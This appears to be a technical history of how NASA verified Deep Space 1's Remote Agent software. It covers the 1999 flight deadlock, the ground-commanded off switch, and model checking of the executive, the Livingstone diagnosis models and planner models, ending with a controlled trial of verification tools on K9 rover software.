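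The boards' refusal to fix known bugs was sensible, because any fix produces a program that nobody has tested as a whole, and repeating the tests on the realistic platforms would have taken weeks. The team often kept the old code and restricted the scenario to avoid the bug. Patching this deadlock also carried an obvious risk, because a critical section that didn't release the processor when the task fell asleep would make the occasional deadlock certain.

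According to Nayak and colleagues, the project decided as it did because the patch had not had enough testing and because experience on the ground testbeds suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. The first reason is strong, but the second is weaker, because the same experience would have led the project to expect no deadlock on Tuesday either. Going by the flight alone, one deadlock in roughly 20 hours suggests a chance of about one in four for a six-hour run. That estimate is surely too crude, since it rests on a single event, but after a deadlock in flight it was hard to justify calling the chance very low.

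The decision not to patch the software still seems right, because a second deadlock would have done little harm. The team now knew what the deadlock looked like, and had prepared and tested a procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives if it recurred. An error in the patch might have caused a problem they had never seen. The deadlock did not recur, and two days later Rayman reported that the experiment had met all its objectives.

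### The off switch

Deep Space 1 did not depend on the Remote Agent by the time of the flight, which limited the damage a failure could do. According to Bernard and colleagues, the project had originally chosen it as part of the probe's flight software but reduced it to an experiment in March 1997. The Remote Agent connected to the rest of the spacecraft through the RAX (Remote Agent Experiment) manager, a small program that was part of the ordinary flight software and was on board from launch. The manager started the Remote Agent and relayed its messages. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable the Remote Agent. The manager would first cut off its communication with the flight software and then stop the LISP program, so a malfunctioning Remote Agent could not prevent the shutdown. Nayak and colleagues write that this did much to convince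 the project that its controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

With the switch in place, the team saw only two ways the Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft. It could use too much memory, processor time or downlink capacity, or it could issue improper commands. The team tested for the first danger with a script written to consume those resources. To catch improper commands, engineers for each subsystem reviewed records of the expected scenarios, and a program checked the commands against the flight rules.

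The deadlock prevented the executive from issuing a necessary command, and the ion engine kept running. This failure fit neither category, since the executive used no excess resources and issued no improper command. Checking a list of commands against flight rules will catch a bad command more readily than one that is missing because the software has stopped. The executive had sent a back-up shutdown command when it started the engine, and Rayman credits this command with turning the engine off.

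The onboard fault protection did not use the switch because the spacecraft itself was healthy. The Remote Agent's telemetry also included "still alive" messages from its components, but a program can keep sending these while two of its tasks wait for each other forever. It took people who knew the plan to notice that an expected command was missing. They left the deadlocked program in place for nine more hours to find out what was wrong before switching it off.

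## Could the tools have caught the flight error, and why had nobody used them on it?

Five days after the flight deadlock, the NASA Ames group behind the 1997 study reproduced it with a model checker. They had spent a weekend on the executive's code, starting without knowing where the error was, and built a small model for the checker. Before they ran it, they already suspected the right lines because they recognized the mistake from 1997.

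### A weekend without the answer

The group heard on Tuesday, May 18, that something had gone wrong on Deep Space 1 and offered to help. On Friday morning the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error, to see "how long it would take for formal methods to come up with it". That afternoon the group decided to treat the challenge as an experiment, which Havelund and colleagues call "clean room" because the verifiers had no contact with the people who had debugged the flight software. They gave themselves until Monday, when the Remote Agent team would return from mission control. The deadline meant that they worked while the people who knew the answer were away, and it imitated a real emergency in which operators need help quickly.

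They did know that the executive's code contained an error and that data from the spacecraft had been enough to identify it. They had also heard that it involved "handshaking", an exchange of signals, between a planner process and an executive process. This hint may have been slightly wrong, since Nayak and colleagues place both tasks in the executive, but it pointed to code in which tasks wait for each other.

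The group split into two teams. The front-end team started reading the code on Friday afternoon and cut out about 700 suspicious lines that could more or less stand alone, though it wasn't sure they contained the error. On Saturday afternoon it handed the lines to the back-end team and explained the control and data structures, but didn't say which part it suspected. The back-end team spent most of its time working out what the code did. By Sunday morning it had an abstract model in Java, and Java PathFinder found a deadlock in it that turned out to be the one from the flight.

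### From LISP to Java to PROMELA

Java PathFinder grew out of the 1997 study. In *Program Model Checking as a New Trend*, Havelund and Visser recall that the LISP code was hard to translate because it was undocumented and used many layers of macros. Abstraction, or deciding what to leave out, was easier. They hoped the same study might take a single day if a tool did the translation and helped with the abstraction, and the programmer ran the check.

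The group wanted to analyze a popular, object-oriented language simpler than C++, so they chose Java, although NASA then programmed mostly in C. The first version of the tool translated Java into PROMELA and used SPIN for the search. It took eight months to develop and had 6,000 lines of LISP.

The flight code was also in LISP, which Java PathFinder couldn't read, so the back-end team still translated it by hand. The weekend therefore showed that Java was convenient for writing models, but it didn't test automatic translation of flight software.

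The model had two tasks and two events, each with its own counter. Only one task at a time could wait for an event or signal it, but the tasks read the counter directly before calling "wait", which left the gap that caused the flight deadlock.

In the LISP program the counters grow without limit, so every exchange produces a new state and a checker's search would never end. The team made the counters count modulo 3 (0, 1, 2, then back to 0), which limits the two event counters and the two numbers stored by the tasks to 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

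Counting modulo 3 can create false errors. After three events the counter is back at its old value, so a task that missed all three would act as if nothing had happened. That can't happen in this exchange. The requester needs a new reply before each new request, so at most one request can arrive between two checks of the counter. But Havelund and colleagues didn't prove this, and they describe the modulo counter as an informal abstraction.

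### Replacing numbers with facts

The group later removed the counters altogether using predicate abstraction, which drops a variable from a program and keeps only chosen facts about it, each either true or false. The deadlock depends on whether the responder's remembered number equals the request counter, not on their actual values, so a user can tell the abstraction tool to delete the numbers and track the fact "remembered = counter".

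The tool then rewrites every statement that used a counter. Signaling an event originally added one to the counter. If the two numbers were equal before, they are unequal afterward, so the fact changes from true to false. If they were unequal before, the fact alone doesn't determine its new value. When the remembered number is 5 and the counter is 6, another event leaves them unequal, but when the remembered number is 6 and the counter is 5, it makes them equal. The abstract program allows both results, and the checker tries each.

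Real counters never fall behind the remembered number, so the second case can't arise. The user can tell the tool to track this as another fact, which settles the result:

counter ≥ remembered → counter + 1 ≠ remembered

(Havelund and colleagues print the comparison the other way round, which looks like a slip because the generated code they show would then be wrong.) Without the extra fact, a second event might seem to cancel the first, and the checker could report a missed event that the real counters would have caught.

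An automatic prover, the Stanford Validity Checker, checks implications like this one while the tool builds the abstract program. The abstract program is sound because it keeps every behavior of the original, but a deadlock found in it could be spurious. Visser and colleagues therefore search first for errors on runs that require no guesses about information the abstraction removed. The original program can provably follow every such run, and Havelund and Visser report that this search finds the Remote Agent deadlock.

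The "original" here is the Java program, which people had written by hand from the LISP, and nobody proved that step correct. The user also has to choose which facts to track, and a poor choice produces a model too crude to be useful.

### Who found the error?

Havelund and Visser say the group discovered the error through code review, because they had seen it before, and used Java PathFinder to confirm it. Members of both teams noticed the resemblance to the daemon, so the back-end team soon knew the suspected spot even though it had been withheld from them. This recognition also explains much of the speed, because it focused the work on one fragment. The abstraction took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks of modeling in 1997.

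The confirmation was still useful. Someone who suspects a race from reading code may have overlooked something that prevents events from happening in the bad order, whereas the checker produced a run of the model that ended in deadlock. But the experiment can't show that model checking was a better way to find the error than the alternatives. The Remote Agent team had already found it with the help of telemetry on the day it occurred, and a reader who remembered the daemon could have found it without running any tool.

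The 1997 study is better evidence that a model checker can find this kind of error unaided, because nobody knew then that the daemon contained a mistake. SPIN found it by checking a general property that the programmers had suggested. The weekend's work showed that the faulty part of the executive was simple enough to model. Together they make a fairly good case that SPIN would have found the flight error if somebody had modeled that part of the code before the flight and checked the right property.

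### What a blind search would have needed

Without the hint and the memory of 1997, the verifiers would have had to consider the whole executive. In 1997 they modeled about 250 lines of LISP per person-week. At that rate, the 700 lines alone would have taken nearly three person-weeks, and they would have had to model the rest of the code too.

The Ames group came closer to a blind search in 1998, when the aerospace company Honeywell asked it to look for an error that testing had missed in DEOS, an operating system for business aircraft. According to Havelund and Visser, the group didn't know what the error was, where it was or how to check for it. The group had some help, because Honeywell supplied only the 1,500 lines of code, out of 10,000, needed to show the error. Finding it took three person-months, with one spent translating the code and most of the rest spent building an artificial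 environment to drive it.

A blind search of the executive would also have needed a suitable property. SPIN looks for deadlocks without any specification, but by default it reports only states in which no task at all can move. In the two-task model, the flight error produces such a state. On the spacecraft other tasks kept running, and the operators could still send low-level commands through the executive. A model of the whole executive would therefore probably have passed the default check. To catch the error, the verifiers would have had to state something like

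□ (request → ◇ reply)

and to do that they would have had to know that one of these tasks owed the other a reply.

The size of the search was another obstacle. The developers of the first Java PathFinder thought it could handle programs of up to about 2,000 lines, and it couldn't translate Java's standard libraries. They replaced it with a version that runs compiled Java on its own virtual machine, without PROMELA or SPIN. This version covered the whole language but was at least ten times slower than SPIN, and Visser and colleagues didn't expect model checking alone to scale much beyond 10,000 lines. They released the new version in February 2001, and more than 100 organizations had registered to use it by the time Havelund and Visser wrote their account. NASA later included it in a controlled trial on rover software.

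The group tried the new version on the Remote Agent deadlock, adding tasks to make the model more like the real system. Havelund and Visser report that an exhaustive search for the deadlock runs out of memory. A search that prioritizes states with many blocked tasks finds it in seconds, though it can't show that a program is free of deadlocks.

Visser and colleagues also tried the Eraser algorithm, which looks more promising for a blind search. It monitors a single run of a program and records which locks each task holds whenever it uses a shared variable. If no single lock is held during every use of a variable, it warns of a possible race. In the Java model, a task that signals an event holds that event's lock while it changes the counter, but the other task reads the counter without holding any lock. Eraser can detect this even if the run never hits the order of events that causes the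 deadlock. It flagged the counter immediately. The model checker then examined only the two tasks involved and found the deadlock. The whole process took 25 seconds.

The algorithm needed no guidance on where to look within the model, but people had built the model around lines of code they already suspected. Using Eraser on the executive itself would have required a version for LISP. A race warning also doesn't show whether the race is harmful, so the group followed it with model checking.

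### Why nobody had checked the new code

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 study didn't cover the code that failed. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, and the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole Remote Agent. Also, the programmers wrote the faulty code after the study had ended.

The second reason fully explains why the 1997 study missed the error, but not why nobody checked the new code before May 1999. SPIN was available, and the group had already found the same mistake in the daemon. The limited assignment explains this better, since nobody had the job of checking new code as it arrived.

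The bug counts also gave managers little reason to check the executive's concurrency. Bernard and colleagues list 580 problem reports filed between April 1997 and April 1999, of which 100 concerned the executive. Most of those 100 were about connecting it to the planner and Livingstone, and hardly any were caused by ESL, the language underneath it. But a race that almost never shows up in tests produces almost no bug reports, so the low count was little evidence that there were no races.

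Another possible explanation is that the team never turned the 1997 finding into a rule for new code. The rule would have required any code that tests an event counter and then waits to do both inside one critical section. A reviewer could have enforced it without a model checker by searching the source code for every wait.

The evidence only partly supports this explanation. Visser and colleagues report that the same pattern occurred in several places in the code and that a critical section protected it everywhere except in the place that failed. They call the exception "simply an omission". The programmers evidently knew about the precaution, whether from the 1997 study or from ordinary experience, but they seem to have lacked a routine check that would catch the one place where somebody forgot it.

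In Bell's interview, Garret, who wrote ESL, blames the error on breaking a different unwritten rule, the one against bypassing ESL's own constructs. The two explanations are compatible, because code that bypassed those constructs would have needed its critical sections written by hand. Garret also remembers a formal proof that programs couldn't deadlock if they used only ESL's constructs. If he means the 1997 study, it didn't prove that. Both properties it checked failed, and Havelund and Visser say their goal was to find errors, not to prove complete correctness.

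If the team believed in 1999 that ESL had such a proof, that could have been one more reason not to check the new code, though this is speculation based on Garret's memory. Neither the verifiers nor the Remote Agent team mentions anyone searching the new code for the 1997 pattern before the flight. The front-end team's reading on the weekend of May 21 came close to such a search and took about a day.

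## What did formal analysis find in planners and diagnosis models?

Formal tools found several errors in Livingstone's diagnosis models that ordinary testing had missed. They found much less in planner models, partly because the real models were too large to check in full. The tools also weren't designed to detect the Remote Agent planner's main problem before the flight, which was running out of time even though its reasoning was correct.

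The planner and Livingstone depend on their domain models much more than the executive does, so formal analysis concentrated on those models. Pecheur and Simmons, in *From Livingstone to SMV*, compare Livingstone's engine to a compiler, which C programmers trust without checking. They expect most errors to be in the domain model. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) report the same experience in their preface to a workshop on verifying planners.

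The Remote Agent's bug counts don't fit this picture very well. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) sorts 193 planner bugs into four categories, and the largest is the engine, with 57 bugs. An engine probably has to be used on many projects before we should trust it as we trust a compiler.

### Translating Livingstone's models

A Livingstone model describes a spacecraft as a set of components, each in one of a few modes. A valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Its flow takes rough values ("off", "low", "nominal" or "high") instead of exact numbers, and each mode limits which values are possible. In the closed mode, the flow must be off. A command can move the valve from closed to open, and a fault can occur at any moment.

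A Livingstone model is already a small finite state machine, so a model checker can use it without further abstraction. Pecheur and Simmons wrote a 4,000-line program that translates Livingstone models for SMV, a symbolic model checker from Carnegie Mellon University. The translation is fairly direct because in both systems all components change state at the same time. The program also translates the properties to be checked and converts any counterexample back into Livingstone's terms. Livingstone models therefore did not need the hand translation that had taken up most of the 1997 study.

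Some of the checks apply to any Livingstone model. Each mode has a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, move to that mode", and exactly one condition should hold at each step. If two hold, the model demands that the valve enter two modes at once, which is impossible. If none holds, the model doesn't determine what the valve does next. For a mode with conditions g₁ to gₙ, the translator can generate both requirements automatically:

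□ (in this mode → no two of g₁, …, gₙ hold together)

□ (in this mode → at least one of g₁, …, gₙ holds)

Other checks test which states the model can reach. If no sequence of events leads to a mode, some condition in the model is probably wrong. *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts* (Pecheur, 2001) explains that engineers can also describe a scenario they expect and check whether the model can pass through its stages in order. These properties require only that some possible future leads to the desired state, while the executive's "eventually" properties had to hold in every future. Searching for deadlocks would be pointless because another fault can nearly always occur, which lets the model move to another state.

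Pecheur and Simmons checked Deep Space 1's Livingstone model, which had several thousand lines, for consistency, completeness and unreachable modes. They found several bugs that extensive testing had missed, though they described the bugs as minor.

Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a larger model, of a plant that would make rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. SMV confirmed, among other things, that the modeled plant could reach its normal operating conditions and recover from failures. An early version of the model had 10¹⁷ states, according to Pecheur's overview *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, and a later one had about 10⁵⁵. Visiting those states one by one, at a billion per second, would take around 10³⁹ years. In 2001 a modified SMV took 29 seconds to check that all 163 component modes were reachable.

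The standard version of SMV ran out of memory on this model. The modified version first looked for variables whose values followed from other variables, such as the flow out of a pipe, which always equals the flow into it. Removing these cut the model from 588 binary variables to 379.

The state space was also extremely broad but shallow, which helped. Valves and tanks mostly wait for commands, and any of them can fail at any time, so a single step can lead to an enormous number of states. But every state of the plant was within three steps of the start, and a symbolic checker handles each step as one operation on a whole set of states. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and checking 10⁵⁵ states here was not necessarily harder than checking 200,000 states of the executive.

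According to Pecheur, the engineer who ran the checks at Kennedy still faced a steep learning curve. The translator meant that users didn't have to learn SMV's language, but someone still had to decide which properties mattered. SMV's counterexamples list the states that lead to a violation but don't show which of the many variables in those states caused it.

### Two histories that look the same

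Even a correct model and a sound engine can't diagnose a fault if the sensors provide too little information. In *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada showed how to test for this before a system is built. Their method searches for two histories that have identical commands and sensor readings but end in conditions the diagnosis needs to tell apart.

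Their example has two valves. A pneumatic valve controls the flow to an engine, and a spring holds it closed. To open it, the controller opens a smaller solenoid valve, which lets gas pressure push against the spring. Two switches sense the pneumatic valve's position, but the solenoid valve has no sensor. Suppose the controller commands the solenoid valve to open, but the switches show that the pneumatic valve has stayed closed.

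| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | solenoid valve stuck closed | pneumatic valve stuck closed |
| Command | open the solenoid valve | open the solenoid valve |
| Gas pressure on the pneumatic valve | absent | present |
| Switch readings | closed | closed |

The histories differ only in the gas pressure, which no sensor measures. If the two faults need different repairs, no diagnosis program can choose the right repair from this information. A pressure sensor between the valves would distinguish the two faults.

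Cimatti and colleagues call such a pair of histories a critical pair. To find one, they build a twin model, which contains two copies of the system that receive the same commands and must produce the same sensor readings. The hidden states of the copies, x₁ and x₂, can differ. If c₁ and c₂ are the two conditions to be told apart, the checker looks for a run of the twin model that satisfies

◇ (c₁(x₁) ∧ c₂(x₂))

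They prove that a diagnosis program can always distinguish the two conditions if and only if no critical pair exists. If one exists, any program receives the same information in both histories and must give the same answer. If none exists, a program could list every state consistent with the commands and readings so far, and the list would never include states of both kinds.

Almost any system would fail this test if the engineer applied it to everything at once. A valve that is stuck closed looks exactly like a healthy closed valve until someone tries to open it. The engineer therefore has to state when the diagnosis must succeed, for example after the controller has opened and closed the valve at least once. The engineer can also limit the number of faults. In the valve example, a limit of one fault per history rules out the possibility that both switches are broken instead, but it doesn't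 rule out the pair in the table.

The method's main practical difficulty is size, because pairing every state with every other can square the number of states. Cimatti and colleagues tried it on a Livingstone model of the main propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. Even after simplification, the twin model had about 600 variables. Symbolic checkers of the kind used on the Mars plant produced no answer in 24 hours. A newer method solved every problem in under two seconds. It turns the search into a large logical formula and uses a program to look for values that make the formula true. The models were again shallow, which probably helped because the formula has to describe every step of a run.

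While refining one of these properties, the team noticed that the X-34 model behaved unexpectedly. The cause was a missing statement in the model, which others had tested repeatedly.

### Running the real diagnosis engine

Checks on the model alone assume the engine works perfectly. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, tested the engine and model together. Their tool connects the real Livingstone program to a simulated spacecraft. It injects a fault into the simulator, gives Livingstone only the commands and sensor readings, and compares the diagnosis with the fault. It then restores a saved state and tries a different event, much as a model checker would.

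The tool searched the X-34 model using a script that combined a sequence of commands with a choice of faults. The script produced 10,216 states, which took over three hours to search at about 52 a minute. That is a tiny part of the model's roughly 10⁵⁵ states, but the tool ran the actual program.

Deciding what counted as an error was hard. Livingstone returns a list of possible diagnoses, and at first the tool reported an error whenever none of them matched the injected faults exactly. This produced 9,621 errors, of which only 137 were nontrivial. Most of the others came from faults that had no visible effect yet, such as a stuck valve that nobody had tried to move. Under a weaker rule, the tool reported an error only if every diagnosis on the list included a fault that hadn't happened. This left five errors, all worth investigating. But it excluded the other 132 nontrivial cases, and it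 can never detect Livingstone reporting no faults when something has failed.

In one of the five cases, a helium valve failed to close, but Livingstone instead diagnosed a fault in the switch that sensed the valve's position. Specialists traced the mistake to the model's estimates of how likely each fault was, and adjusting them solved the problem. The diagnosability check could not have found this error, because it does not consider how likely faults are.

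The tool also found a bug in the engine itself. When Livingstone restored a saved state, it failed to restore some of its internal constraints and then gave wrong diagnoses. The test tool relied heavily on restoring saved states, so the bug may have mattered less in normal use. Still, the model checks had been run on the assumption that the engine was correct.

### From small planner models to a satellite

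Planner models are harder to translate because they contain durations and quantities such as power. The first experiment at NASA Ames left these out. In 1998 John Penix, Charles Pecheur and Klaus Havelund took a small planner model of an autonomous robot and translated it by hand for three model checkers, SMV, SPIN and Murphi. Pecheur reports that they found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi took about 30 seconds each. SMV could express the planner's constraints directly and didn't have to list the many states they allowed one at a time.

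In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund added time to the analysis. UPPAAL is a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Their example is a rover that leaves its spacecraft to fetch a rock. Each thing that can change, such as the rover's activity, becomes one automaton. The rover's clock starts at zero when it begins picking up the rock. If the pickup takes between 3 and 9 time units, the automaton can't leave that state before the clock reaches 3 and must leave by 9. A shared signal makes the pickup end at the same moment the rock comes on board.

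In this setting, a planning goal becomes a question of whether a state can be reached. UPPAAL found that the rock could be with the rover and returned a sequence of states that corresponded to the planner's own plan. A checker can therefore confirm independently that a plan exists. It could also find missing constraints, for example by showing that two activities that must exclude each other can overlap. But Khatib and colleagues demonstrated this only on the rover example. They write that planning models are much too complex to translate in full, so someone would first have to build abstract versions.

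Researchers at JPL went back to analysis that left out time. In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) proposed rewriting a planner's input model in PROMELA and using SPIN to look for undesirable plans. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues then automated the translation for ASPEN, the planner aboard NASA's Earth Observing 1 satellite.

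One paper illustrates the use of SPIN with an invented rover that drills for samples and transmits the results. The researchers used SPIN to check the claim that the rover never transmits, so any counterexample was a plan in which it did. In the first plan SPIN found, the rover transmitted the results before drilling, because the model didn't require the data buffer to be full. After the researchers corrected this, SPIN found no plan. The battery started with 75 units and charging added 25, which exactly covered the 70 for drilling and the 30 for transmitting, but the model also required at least 10 units to remain.

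The satellite's real model had over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines, and its designers worried that two instruments might read from and write to the data recorder at the same time. SPIN explored 2.5 billion states in 8 hours on eight processors and found no such conflict. The search was incomplete because it used a compressed record of visited states, which can make the checker mistake a new state for an old one. The JPL team says the tool verifies the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", but this is hard to judge without knowing how much of the state space was left unexplored.

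Leaving out durations is a safe abstraction for this property, because it should only add possible orders of events. But SPIN may then report conflicts that real durations would prevent.

False alarms can also come from sequences that respect every constraint but achieve no goal, since a planner would never return one as a plan. Shrinah and Eder (2018) warn in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* that unrestricted model checking produces such counterexamples. The JPL team likewise advises checking only sequences that achieve a meaningful goal.

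The errors found in these three lines of work came from a small robot model and an invented example. They are decent evidence that model checkers can find mistakes in planner models, but weak evidence of how many the checkers would find in a model as large as the Remote Agent's.

### Correct searches that ran out of time

A planner can fail by producing an incorrect plan or by producing none within its time limit. The Remote Agent's testers, Smith and colleagues, would have liked to prove that the domain model never allowed an incorrect plan, but they judged this almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning no procedure could settle every case. Instead they wrote the requirements in formal logic, asked spacecraft engineers to review them in English, and had a program check every plan the tests produced. A typical requirement was "if the plan contains activity A, it also contains activity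 B at the right time relative to A". The same program checked the plans against the domain model's own constraints, to test whether the planner's engine enforced them.

These checks were useful, but they only work when the planner produces a plan. Nayak and colleagues report that new planner problems found outside the formal tests led to 22 change requests in 1999. In the vast majority of these cases, the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a plan in time.

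This happened because the planner made one choice after another and, when it got stuck, undid the most recent choice first. Suppose the mistake was an early choice, and the planner has since made ten more, each with three options. In the worst case, it tries all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of the later choices before it reconsiders the early one. This doesn't break any rule, and with unlimited time the planner would find the plan.

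One cause of the late failures was a wrong assumption about how long turns would take. The planner got the duration of each turn from the attitude control software, and the testers supplied durations of up to 20 minutes. Real turns could take more than an hour, which left less time for other activities.

The change from a six-day scenario to a two-day one also removed the slack between activities. With slack, the planner could usually fit in an activity without revisiting earlier choices, but now it had to backtrack. (Smith and colleagues write at one point that the new scenario exposed no new bugs, and at another that it caused new failures to find a plan. Perhaps they didn't count a slow but correct search as a bug.)

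The test generator also left some combinations of parameter values untested. It included every pair of chosen values in at least one test, but one problem depended on three values: the time needed to start the ion engine, the length of the turn to the first asteroid, and the time until the next navigation window. If each of three parameters has five test values, 25 well-chosen tests can cover every pair, but they cover only 25 of the 125 triples. The chosen values were also samples from a continuous range, so the combination that caused the problem might not have been among the 125.

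A check of logical consistency would have missed most of these failures, because it only determines whether the constraints allow a plan, and in these cases they did. The planner's own search also had to find a plan within the limit from every situation likely to arise. Whether it could depends on the order in which the engine tries its options and on the speed of the processor, and the domain model contains neither. UPPAAL might find a plan quickly using a completely different search, so its speed would not show how long the Remote Agent's planner would take.

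A timed model could have revealed plans that a long turn would make impossible. But someone would have had to specify the maximum turn time, and would probably have used the same 20 minutes.

Modeling the planner's search as well would be much harder. In *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, Brat and Jonsson consider it somewhat futile to try to cover a planner's whole search space with verification tools, since planners exist to find intricate solutions in enormous spaces. They recommend checking the domain model and the basic operations on plans instead. This seems sensible, but testing would still have to check whether the planner meets its time limit.

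### Twenty-five boundary times

The team understood these failures too late to rebuild the test suite. They first designed the two-day scenario to avoid the combinations of constraints known to cause trouble. Then they concentrated on the most important variation, which was when the planner might have to make a new plan. A fault could require one at almost any time.

The team could not test every possible start time. Moving the start by a minute usually changes only the times of the activities, not which activities the plan contains or how they are arranged. At certain start times, however, the arrangement changes. In a hypothetical case, too little time might remain to take pictures before the engine has to start. The team used their knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 such boundary times by hand, then ran 88 tests with plans that started at, near or between them.

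The tests revealed two new bugs. From the results, the team also concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of all possible start times. If those times covered the whole two-day scenario, this amounts to about 14 minutes in total. Had the team picked 88 start times at random, the chance of hitting one of the bad ones would have been

1 − 0.995⁸⁸ ≈ 36%

The team accepted the remaining risk and prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if the planner did fail.

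The boundary times worked much like an abstraction in model checking, because they divided an endless range of cases into a few groups within which cases should behave alike. But here the team ran the real planner on each group, so the results included its search time. People chose the boundaries, however, and could have overlooked one. Nayak and colleagues believed that a program could eventually derive such tests from the domain model throughout development, instead of in the last weeks before a flight.

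## Did formal tools beat testing in a controlled trial?

In a controlled trial at NASA's Ames Research Center, two teams using formal tools found more planted concurrency errors than a team of conventional testers did in the same number of hours. The results were much less clear for errors in how the software carried out its plans.

Formal tools had already found errors in the Remote Agent's executive and in Livingstone's models that testing had missed, but nobody in those studies gave testers and tool users the same code and the same deadline. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues believed that their experiment, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (2004), was the first controlled comparison of formal tools with testing on a realistic program of industrial size.

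### An interpreter for rover plans

The trial used the executive of K9, a prototype rover on which Ames researchers tried out new autonomy software. The executive interprets a plan, which is a small program. The plan's basic elements are tasks, each commanding one action, such as a drive. Blocks arrange tasks in a sequence, and branches choose between alternatives.

Any element can have conditions on the time or on the rover's state. It can't begin until its wait-for condition holds. It fails unless its start condition holds when it begins, its maintain condition holds throughout, and its end condition holds when it finishes. A flag determines whether the plan continues after a failure.

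In a sample plan, the rover makes two drives. The first must end within 20 seconds of starting. The second must start within 10 seconds of the first one ending, and must end between 1 and 30 seconds after that. In temporal logic with time limits, one of these requirements is

□ (first drive ends → ◇[0, 10 s] second drive starts)

The executive runs as several threads, which are concurrent tasks within one program. One thread steps through the plan, another sends commands to the rover, and two manage the timers. Others check for new plans and for changes in a shared database of the rover's state. With this design, races and deadlocks can arise in many of the same ways as in the Remote Agent's executive.

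The original had about 35,000 lines of C++, of which 9,600 provided the core functions. The tools could read only Java or C, so the researchers translated selected parts and put simple stand-ins in place of others. The Java version had 7,300 lines and the C version 4,500. (A commercial compiler tool produced the first draft of the C version, which people then cut down.)

### Four teams and ten planted errors

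The eight participants were four Ames computer scientists and four doctoral students on summer internships. The organizers put them in teams of two and gave each person the method they knew best.

| Team | Tools | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | a Java debugger | run the executive on chosen plans and inspect the output |
| Static analysis | PolySpace Verifier | examine the C code without running it, looking for errors such as division by zero |
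| Model checking | Java PathFinder | search the possible interleavings of the Java program |
| Runtime analysis | JPaX and DBRover | analyze a record of a single run of the Java program |

Java PathFinder was the model checker that grew out of the Remote Agent work. After three days of training, the teams received three successive versions of the code and had 16 hours to work on each, a total of 384 person-hours for the eight participants. Participants reported every hour and asked all questions by email so that no organizer could accidentally give a hint.

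The organizers took 12 errors from the change log that the executive's developers had kept and put them back into the code. Five were deadlocks, two were data races (threads using the same variable without protection), and five were plan errors, in which the executive departed from the plan's meaning. One deadlock served as a training example, and one race was in code that could never run, which left ten. Each version of the code contained seven known errors, some of them shared with other versions, to imitate repeated testing during development.

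The static analysis team worked on different code, and PolySpace doesn't check for the kind of errors in the log. Brat and colleagues therefore compared only the other three teams.

### The planted errors

Both tool-using teams did better than the testers on deadlocks and races. Brat and colleagues discuss three of the deadlocks and the remaining race individually.

| Planted error | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
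|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | found | found | found |
| Subtler deadlock | missed | found | found |
| Most complex deadlock | missed | missed | found |
| Data race | missed | found in every version | found in the last version |

The runtime analysis team found its concurrency errors with JPaX, usually on the first day with a new version. JPaX can detect a possible deadlock in a run that ended normally. Suppose one thread takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A. If each gets its first lock before either gets its second, both wait forever. This doesn't happen in most runs, and a test passes. But JPaX draws an arrow from A to B whenever a thread takes B while holding A, and reports a possible deadlock if the arrows form a loop. It checks for races with the Eraser algorithm, which had flagged the unprotected counter in the Remote Agent model.

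The most complex deadlock involved threads waiting for signals, so there was no loop of locks for JPaX to find. Only the model checking team caught it. The Remote Agent's deadlock in flight was the same kind.

The runtime analysis team did best on the plan errors, followed by the model checkers and then the testers. The testers missed two errors that appeared only with malformed plans. They had deliberately written some malformed plans, for example with an end time before the start time, but hadn't tried the combinations systematically. If the testers found the other three plan errors, the ranking implies that the model checkers found four and the runtime analysis team found all five.

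The runtime analysis team's success is weak evidence for DBRover, its tool for finding plan errors by checking a run against temporal formulas. Someone had to write the formulas for every plan, and the plans were short enough that the team often found it easier to print what the executive did and read the output. The testers worked in much the same way. One member of the runtime analysis team also spent much of the time reading the code and came to know it about as well as its developer did. DBRover caught some errors that the team had missed in the printed output, but careful reading probably explains much of the difference between the two teams.

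### Eighteen errors nobody had planted

The teams also reported 18 errors (3 deadlocks and 15 plan errors) that the organizers hadn't known about. The testers and the runtime analysis team found nearly all of them, with little overlap. The model checkers found only two, and another team found each of those too.

Brat and colleagues left these unplanted errors out of the comparison because they couldn't tell how many separate defects had caused them. That is a good reason not to rely on the exact counts, but including the errors would have moved model checking from near the top of the ranking to the bottom. They are also the part of the trial most like real work, where nobody has a list of what to find.

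The unplanted errors also complicate the result for concurrency. While working on the last version, the testers changed the threads' priorities and inserted pauses to disturb the scheduling, which exposed two previously unknown deadlocks. Only one of the testers' unplanted errors was also on the model checkers' list, so the model checkers missed at least one of these deadlocks, unless both came from the same defect. Disturbing the scheduling takes little effort, and the testers might have found more of the planted deadlocks if they had started doing it earlier.

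### Hours and false alarms

The participants using model checking got their first error report immediately, then spent hours deciding that it was spurious. Brat and colleagues say there was a real error behind it, but the run it showed could not have happened. That run came from an abstraction the organizers had supplied, in which any query about the time could return any answer. The abstraction kept the model small and covered all real behavior, but it also allowed many impossible runs. To rule those out, the participants would have had to understand the code better than they could in the time available.

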